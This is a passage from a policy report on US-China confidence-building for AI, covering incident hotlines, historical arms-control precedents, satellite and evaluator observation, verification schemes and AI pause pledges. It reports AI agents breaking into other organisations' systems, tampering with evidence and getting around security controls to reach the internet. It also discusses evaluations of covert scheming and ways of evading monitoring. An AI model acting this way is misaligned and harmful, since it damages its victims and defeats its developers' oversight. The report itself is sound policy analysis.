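Only Triolo's trigger would clearly have covered the two break-ins. But agents may soon enter places without permission every day, and officials who receive fifty trivial warnings a week will stop reading them. Governments could send urgent warnings at once and collect the rest in a routine report. Elmgren and Koh also propose sorting cases into three tiers, each with its own procedure. None of the triggers clearly covers the cargo ship incident, although it came closest to a clash between the two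 countries' forces. The American government would also have been reluctant to tell Beijing about it.

### How fast a warning could have arrived

Before a warning can reach another state, the company must notice the incident and tell its government, and officials must decide to pass the information on. A hotline speeds up only the final transmission.

In the Australian case, the other stages took nearly all the time. OpenAI learned what its agent had done 44 to 74 days later, at some point in August, and took at least ten more days to tell the Australian government. A legal deadline might have shortened the second delay but not the first. California's 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents, for example, runs from the day the developer discovers the incident.

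OpenAI was faster with Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That was nine days after the attack began, which is a long time in a crisis. If the target had been a Chinese platform, Chinese officials would have spent a week looking at a coordinated attack by hundreds of programs that had tampered with the evidence. If they had called Washington on 14 July, American officials might have checked with their own agencies and replied in good faith that the United States was not responsible. Six days later that answer would have proved wrong, and Chinese officials would have had less reason to believe the next one.

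It would have been safer for Washington to say that it didn't yet know and would ask its developers to search their records. A question from the victim could then have sped up the investigation, since OpenAI might have examined its agents sooner if officials had asked. The channel would be more useful if it carried such questions as well as warnings.

Triolo argues that both governments need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they can agree on a threshold for telling each other. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting is poorly developed in both countries, but they would open the channel anyway because building domestic systems may take too long. The 2026 cases support Triolo's view that domestic reporting limits how quickly governments can warn each other. But they don't show that the governments should wait to open a channel, because a victim can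 use it before the other side's companies report anything.

### Earlier hotlines and accident agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct line the following August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, since a written message leaves time for careful translation. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* off Egypt, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were taking off from a carrier only to investigate. The Soviet premier passed the message to Egypt. The line was meant to prevent governments from misreading moves like these flights, though nobody knows what Moscow would have done without the message.

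The 1971 accidents agreement between the same two governments added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless. Each government must immediately notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects and this could create such a risk.

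In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into American warning computers, which falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to President Carter a few days later, after the American press had reported the alarm. The two countries' 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents arguably didn't require a warning, because the radars had detected no real objects. Drafters of an AI agreement could make a similar mistake if they listed only the kinds of accident they had already seen.

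The best figures on the effect of such measures come from the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing one another closely, sometimes bumping hulls or aiming their guns. The agreement banned simulated attacks, set rules for manoeuvring near the other side's ships and required the two navies to review incidents every year. Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. The number fell even though the Soviet navy had grown, which gave its ships more chances to collide with American ones.

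The figures come from the American side, and the fall may partly reflect other changes in relations between the two countries. The agreement also set rules for how captains should behave, so its record isn't evidence that communication alone would reduce accidents. The yearly review probably helped because officers knew their superiors would have to explain a dangerous manoeuvre to the other navy. The reviews continued after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

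Nuclear power is a closer match to AI because an accident at a plant can harm people in other countries. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not disclose the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it came into force a month later. The convention requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety there, and to report the time, the place and what is known about the cause.

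The state where an accident happens judges whether the accident meets this test. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists used wind patterns to trace it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government gave notice. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia may not have broken the convention even if the metal came from a Russian plant. An AI agent is harder to trace because it can reach its target through computers in several countries, which makes it harder to identify a government that failed to give notice.

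China and the United States have a leaders' hotline and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, and neither has worked well in a crisis. Elmgren and Koh report that American calls went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the military link require 48 hours' notice. China did not use it when Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and, as the workshop on AI measures noted, refused a call about its balloon in 2023.

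In the first three of these cases, China considered itself the injured party and used silence to show its anger. China would be in the same position if an American AI agent disabled a Chinese hospital. This is a reason to send warnings in writing, as the 1963 line did. A telephone call fails if nobody picks up, but officials can read and act on a written warning while their government publicly refuses to talk.

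### A standing dialogue or a modest start

IAPS wants the warning channel to be part of a permanent institution. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give it four tasks:

- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- set procedures for notifying each other
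- consult after an incident and review what happened

A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. Routine exchanges would give officials practice using the channel before an emergency. Reviews of cases like the Hugging Face incident could show what a warning had left out, and might put some pressure on developers, as the yearly naval meetings probably did on captains.

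The model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think that such meetings can last if they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. But the agreement's record is mixed. It didn't prevent the Hainan collision in 2001, and China cancelled its meetings after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and resumed them only in 2024.

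Elmgren and Koh try to reduce this risk by keeping the channel away from the armed forces. In one option, the State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. China's foreign ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The channel would be voluntary and would handle only technical facts, not disputes about blame. Beijing may also demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh think it will have less reason to if it fears AI accidents as much as Washington does, and they see signs of this in Xi's recent warnings about a loss of control over technology.

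The Brookings scholars expect less. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. His colleague Melanie Sisson did not foresee a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be something to build on. She distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and wants both leaders told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

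The governments could start modestly by exchanging accounts of a few past incidents, which would be compatible with most of the IAPS plan. The disagreement is mainly about whether they would then go further. The Geneva talks, also a modest start, ended after one round.

Asked on 28 September whether the new bilateral mechanism mostly reflected American thinking, China's foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the next round discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would extend the talks from warnings to restraints on developers, which Bessent's offer to compare testing methods would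 not do.

### Weakness and deception

The main objection to warnings is that they help a rival. A government that reports an accident admits that one of its companies lost control of a model, and may reveal a flaw that the rival can exploit. If thieves have stolen a model's weights, a warning could prompt the rival's spies to look for the stolen copy. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

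Warning another state of an AI incident is less risky when that state is the victim. A hospital whose computers have failed already knows that something happened, so telling its government that a faulty agent caused the damage reveals relatively little. Warning a country that hasn't been affected reveals more and may bring the sender no benefit. Governments will probably find it easier to agree first on warning affected states.

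A government could also use the channel to lie, by blaming a deliberate attack on a faulty agent. A warning is therefore more credible if it arrives before the other state complains. Suppose Beijing finds an American agent in one of its networks and thinks there is a 20% chance that the US government sent it. Suppose also that Washington would warn Beijing unprompted in 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, because spies want to stay hidden. A warning then lowers Beijing's estimate to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.64), or about 3%. If no warning comes, the estimate rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53%. If Washington explains only after Beijing complains, that figure should barely change, since Washington would call the intrusion an accident in either case.

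Washington could make a late explanation more convincing by giving Beijing a list of every account the agent had used and every file it had copied, and by helping to shut off the agent's access. An honest government would lose little by doing this, beyond some embarrassment and having to reveal some technical details, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would lose what it had gained. The 1971 agreement's duty to make a stray weapon harmless works in a similar way.

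These figures also show the danger of opening a channel before companies can detect their own accidents. If developers notice so few accidents in time that Washington can warn Beijing of only 10% of them, Beijing can infer nothing from silence, and its estimate should stay at 20%. But if Beijing wrongly believes that Washington can warn it of 80%, it will treat silence as a sign of an attack even when Washington doesn't know about the accident. To avoid this, each government could tell the other how long its developers usually take to discover what their agents have done. In OpenAI's two cases in the summer of 2026, discovery took nine days and more than six weeks.

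## Observing AI development without a right of inspection

A government that receives a notice about a training run, or a warning about a stray agent, will want to check it. The Stockholm and Vienna documents gave states a right to inspect one another's military exercises, but no agreement gives one government a right to enter another's data centres or AI companies. It therefore has to visit sites at its rival's invitation, fly over areas the two have agreed on, or observe from outside without asking permission.

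| Kind of observation | Military example | Closest equivalent in AI | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By invitation | Vienna Document observers | Testers and evaluators whom a developer admits | A model's abilities, test records, answers from staff | Models, records and people that the host leaves out |
| By agreed overflight | Open Skies flights | Flights over data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | What the chips are computing |
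| From outside, without consent | Spy satellites | Satellite images, power use, chip shipments, published papers, staff movements | Where computing capacity is growing, and roughly how fast | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |

### Guests and overflights

Each state invited to watch an exercise under the Vienna Document may send up to two observers of its choice. The host plans their programme, briefs them and provides their transport. They can watch the troops through binoculars, take pictures and question the officers who guide them. But the host may keep them out of restricted sites, and they see only the exercise they were invited to watch.

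The Open Skies Treaty gave the host much less control. President Eisenhower had proposed mutual flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union turned him down. The treaty, signed in 1992 and in effect from 2002, required each member to accept a yearly quota of unarmed observation flights, which was 42 for the United States. The visitors could fly over any part of the country, and the host could restrict a flight only for safety. Their pictures were sharp enough to distinguish a tank from a truck. Any member could buy copies, so a country with no satellites could see the same pictures as the United States.

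Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew 67 missions in its first year. The treaty then declined as the United States and Russia accused each other of breaking it. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights near Georgia, and in September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian flight pass over a military exercise. The United States left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, partly because it doubted that the remaining members would keep their pictures from the Americans. The treaty still has 32 members but has lost the two whose forces mattered most.

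A treaty like Open Skies for data centres would add little to what outsiders can already see. Companies now sell satellite pictures about as sharp as Open Skies allowed, and foreign governments can buy them without permission, though an aircraft with an infrared sensor might also show which cooling units were running. Open Skies is more useful as an example of how refusing access to a place can itself be informative, because when Russia turned away the 2019 flight, the other members at least learned where it didn't want them to look.

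### What a data centre shows from outside

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it takes many months to build and needs a substation, power lines and rows of cooling units. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and planning documents to estimate how much power the largest centres can draw.

A site's power supply limits its training compute. Suppose each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples then needs 140 megawatts and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A site with 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 of these chips, which would need about 200 days. An outsider who knows a site has had 20 megawatts since May can therefore be fairly sure in August that it hasn't completed a run of that size on its own.

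Developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think hidden data centres may be difficult to detect and that tracking the chips would be more reliable. A few factories make nearly all of these chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. Sales records can show where a chip went first, but smuggled chips may leave no such records, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. A buyer can also rent chips to somebody else.

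Outsiders have much more trouble learning what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use can dip together when they exchange results. When chips serve customers, they use more power during the customers' waking hours. In principle a power meter could detect the difference, but an operator could smooth the pattern with batteries or by running meaningless calculations on idle chips. The two kinds of work also overlap, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Scher and Thiergart judge that telling workloads apart by power use is "likely difficult" when a state is trying to deceive.

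Once training has finished, there is even less to see, because running a model takes far fewer chips. A satellite might show that a country can build a powerful model, but not that its army has started to use one.

Publications and staff movements can reveal work that leaves no visible physical trace. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI, since companies now keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. Staff movements may be a better guide. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret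 project without anyone noticing. But a group of researchers who stop appearing at conferences may simply have founded a company.

Some important work is too small to detect reliably. Scher cites research finding that about half of the ideas behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the computing power of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

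### How far a search should change a belief

An observation is useful to the extent that it is more likely when a suspicion is true than when it is false. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that a Chinese developer is carrying out a large hidden run. Its analysts go through power contracts, chip purchases and job moves. Such a search finds a hidden run 60% of the time, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. All these numbers are invented. The chance of a hidden run after the search is:

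if the search finds nothing: (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

if the search finds something: (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

A negative result more than halves the estimated probability of a hidden training run. After a positive result, a hidden run is more likely than not, but there is still a 43% chance of a false alarm, so Washington should ask for an explanation before it accuses anyone.

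Now suppose the suspicion concerns one large building, which has a 10% chance of housing a training run and otherwise serves customers. A satellite picture shows new cooling units. They appear at 90% of training sites, but also at 85% of serving sites. The chance that the building houses a training run becomes

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 10.5%.

Washington has learned almost nothing from the picture, even if it is perfectly sharp. About 43 independent signs of this quality would equal one positive result from the search. An intelligence agency that collects hundreds of such pictures may greatly overestimate how much it knows.

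Concealment weakens good evidence in the same way. If the developer learns how the analysts work and hides well enough that the analysts find only 10% of hidden runs, a clean search lowers the estimated chance of a hidden run only from 10% to 9.5%. Using different kinds of evidence helps, because the developer has to defeat all of them. Two clean searches of the original quality would lower the chance to about 2%, provided that they would not both miss a run for the same reason.

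Suspicious governments are also harder to reassure. A government that is 50% sure its suspicion is correct will still be about 30% sure after a search finds nothing. Outside observation will therefore be most reassuring to governments that were not very worried to begin with.

### Tests before release

Government institutes test models at the developer's invitation, and these tests can reveal abilities and weaknesses that satellites can't. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* covers a joint British and American test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. With the right software tools, it beat human experts on some biology questions. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

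The test showed the two governments how much the model might help an attacker, but not how Anthropic had trained it or what the company was training next. The results applied only to the version they received. A rival government's experts could also try to reproduce the published scores once the model was on sale.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and processes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". Until then outsiders had usually had much less access. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they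 left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR such access, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The arrangement lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require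 narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

Other evaluators have more limited roles. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI chose four research groups for its first pilots, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Their tasks and limits differ, and so do those of METR at Anthropic:

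| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run at first |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | May not publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
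| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | May not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the reasoning the models write out before answering. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing but not for the work. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

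Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the outside groups in OpenAI's assessment pilots seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge.

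These limits weaken the pilots as a costly signal. A dishonest company risks much less by letting outsiders in when it chooses whom they meet and which models they may write about. Transluce's partial answer is to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

### What a foreign government could rely on

Chinese officials would have only the public versions of these reports. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its terms do not list any government as a recipient.

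METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a public version can contain. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, in a project that began before the September pledge. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR disclosed the existence of three unreleased models and the approximate months their training ended. No government is publicly known to have told a rival as much about its country's training runs, even after the runs had ended.

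But the reasons behind the main conclusion are largely missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His reason is fair, but it applies especially to the readers in Beijing whom a confidence-building measure would need to convince.

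To rely on outside review of Anthropic's risk report, a reader abroad has to trust METR, an American nonprofit that Anthropic chose. There is some evidence that METR deserves that trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A reader can reasonably give the second finding more weight than the first because it is awkward for Anthropic.

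Even a completely trustworthy evaluator can only vouch for what it sees. A clean report on Anthropic could not rule out a secret government project, and since both companies that made the pledge are American, the US government learns nothing about DeepSeek from it. A foreign government could rely on the present reports for specific facts that the company had no reason to want published, but not as proof that nothing else was going on.

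The Vienna rules let guests pick their own observers, which suggests one improvement. An American company is unlikely to admit evaluators picked by Beijing, but both governments might accept a group from a third country. The group could publish a redacted report, as METR does, and Chinese readers would at least have less reason to distrust the people who wrote it.

### What verification would add

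Researchers have designed stricter checks for governments that want to limit AI but don't trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices that monitor the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. If a state defeated one layer, another might still detect the violation.

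Scher and Thiergart explain how a data centre could show that it had *not* carried out a large run. It would keep a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors would check samples by running some of the work again on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then show that the unexplained time was too short for a violation. Take the cluster of 100,000 chips again. Over 90 days it has 9 million chip-days, each worth about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. If inspectors can account for 8.5 million of them, the other 500,000 could have produced about

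5 × 10^5 × 3.5 × 10^19 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP,

far less than 10^26. In fact, accounting for just over two thirds of the time would be enough to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP at this site. But ten such sites, each with 500,000 unexplained chip-days, could together exceed that figure, so inspectors would need to know about all of them.

Another method would make large training runs impractical instead of detecting them. Operators would connect chips in small groups, say 128, with fast links within each group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to check that nobody had changed the wiring.

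Experts disagree about how feasible it is to build devices that would check a chip's work without revealing it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Such a device would have to withstand a government that owns the building where the chip is housed and has months to take the chip apart.

Governments and companies could offer several simpler steps now, without a treaty:

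- Governments could promise not to hide large data centres or disguise their power supply. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START barred interference with the other side's means of monitoring, which included satellites.
- A company could invite foreign officials to count the chips in a data centre and leave cameras there to show that nobody moves them.
- Companies could let employees speak to outside interviewers, and governments could protect those who report a hidden project.
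- Cloud companies could check that a developer had notified its government before renting it enough chips for a large run, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests.
- A developer could accept resident auditors. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

None of these needs new technology, but all except the first depend on companies admitting visitors or sharing their records. A visit to one building shows only what is in that building. It would be most useful where satellite images had already raised questions about a site, since counting the chips could settle whether the site was large enough to matter.

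### Exchanging locations and capabilities

Barnett proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. He expects this to help each side judge how close the other is to a dangerous system, and to build some of the trust they would need for a stricter agreement later. Because he works at MIRI, governments that oppose a ban may distrust this exchange, as they might distrust the notices in MIRI's plan. But he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

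The first objection is that a list of data centres can also be used as a list of targets. Barnett himself writes that governments might in extreme cases have to disrupt a violator's AI development by force, and officials who read this will hesitate to supply addresses. An address could also help spies decide whose staff to approach and which cables to tap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal other secrets.

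This objection is fairly weak for the largest commercial sites, because satellites can photograph them and companies often announce where they are building. It is much stronger for military sites, which governments would probably leave off their lists. Exchanging incomplete lists could still help. If Beijing later found a large American data centre that wasn't on Washington's list, it could ask about that specific omission.

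In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of their locations every January. They have exchanged lists since 1992, and continued after they fought in Kashmir in 1999, though each country's first list reportedly left out an enrichment plant. The agreement directly addresses the fear that disclosed sites will become targets, because each side reveals its sites in return for a promise not to attack them. The United States and China could make a similar agreement for civilian data centres. The promise might not survive a war, but each side already knows where most of the other's large sites are, so neither would give up much by sharing a list.

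Exchanging information about unreleased models is harder to defend than exchanging the addresses of buildings, because it would reveal far more and each government therefore has more to lose. Anthropic would not let METR publish what was speeding up its research, so it is unlikely to want Washington to give Beijing the same facts. A government that learned it was behind might also order its developers to work faster. Neither side could check the other's claims about models without evaluators it trusted, whereas it could at least use satellites to observe the listed buildings.

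The two governments could instead exchange answers to narrow questions, such as whether any developer in their country has a model that can carry out a certain cyberattack without help. A yes or no gives a competitor less to copy than test scores do. But a "no" would provide little assurance until evaluators both sides accept had examined the relevant models, and a "yes" might cause the alarm the exchange was meant to prevent. Exchanging locations is a more realistic first step.

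## Promises to slow down or pause that nobody can check

A non-binding promise is least likely to hold when it requires restraint. A developer that stops training loses part of its lead, whereas a government loses little by telling a rival where its large data centres are. The developer also has trouble proving that it has stopped, because from outside, a data centre serving customers looks much like one training a model.

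### Three kinds of pause

An *unconditional pause* starts on a set date, whatever rivals do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter that asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI. No major developer announced that it had stopped.

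A pause *conditional on danger* begins when a model crosses some threshold or when safeguards fall behind. The companies that signed at Seoul made this kind of promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The developer normally decides whether the condition has been met, so an outsider would have to check its judgement as well as its conduct.

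A pause *conditional on rivals* begins only if others stop too. A developer loses the least lead this way, but the condition can produce a deadlock. Suppose two developers each sincerely promise to stop as soon as they see the other stop. If neither can see how the other is using its chips, both will keep training indefinitely without breaking their word.

### Anthropic's pledge and its withdrawal

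Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict safeguards, and the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It also promised to define the fourth level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had dropped this second promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that it had set thresholds for the fourth level, although it had not published the detailed warning tests it originally promised.

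Version 3.0 of the policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, withdrew the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would now stop for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The promise therefore applies only when a pause would least harm Anthropic's competitive position, and outsiders can't tell how large its managers think their lead is.

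According to the theory of reputation, breaking or withdrawing a promise should make it harder to find partners later. Any damage to Anthropic from the withdrawal was hard to see. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record.

### The calls for pacing

By June, Anthropic was arguing for a pause on the condition that its rivals paused too. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that a single developer stopping would only change who was in the lead. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier.

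In late July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that AI systems that help build their successors would soon improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support international efforts to pace this work, but the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that the signatories did not say how. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

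Amodei adopted the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, developers would let evaluators work inside their companies, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would try to coordinate with China.

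Amodei made clear that pacing does not mean halting training. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote two days later that it doesn't mean stopping either, only progressing more slowly than would otherwise be possible (Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026)). Such a promise is almost impossible to check, because nobody knows how fast the company would have gone without it. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promise, since without it the company might have improved them three times as fast.

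In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work at least five times between August and November 2026. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to harden its research systems and monitor more of them (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). On 31 August, Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, described its own pause.

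*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped work on its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model.

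| Pause | What stopped | How long | Who outside could confirm it | Did a rival slow in response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Nobody, as far as is public | None announced it |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Possibly METR, which was studying internal data | None announced it |
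| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | No end date given | Nobody, as far as is public | None announced it |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | No end date given | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale | None announced it |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, into January | Probably METR's embedded evaluators | OpenAI proposed limits but announced no matching delay |

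METR may have seen Anthropic's August pause, but its published conclusions are about the speed of research. Its study ended on 29 October, before the November delay became public. By mid-November OpenAI was arranging for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run, so OpenAI had presumably restarted training or was about to.

Canceling a release restrains a developer less than delaying a training run, because the model already exists and staff may still use it. Barnett points out that a government that knows a rival has trained a dangerous model may be unable to confirm that every copy is gone.

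The companies also kept selling other models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in early November, with a cybersecurity rating of "critical", according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, states that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, but gives no dates. It also notes that the company had updated its best models in recent months.

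### Why they stopped

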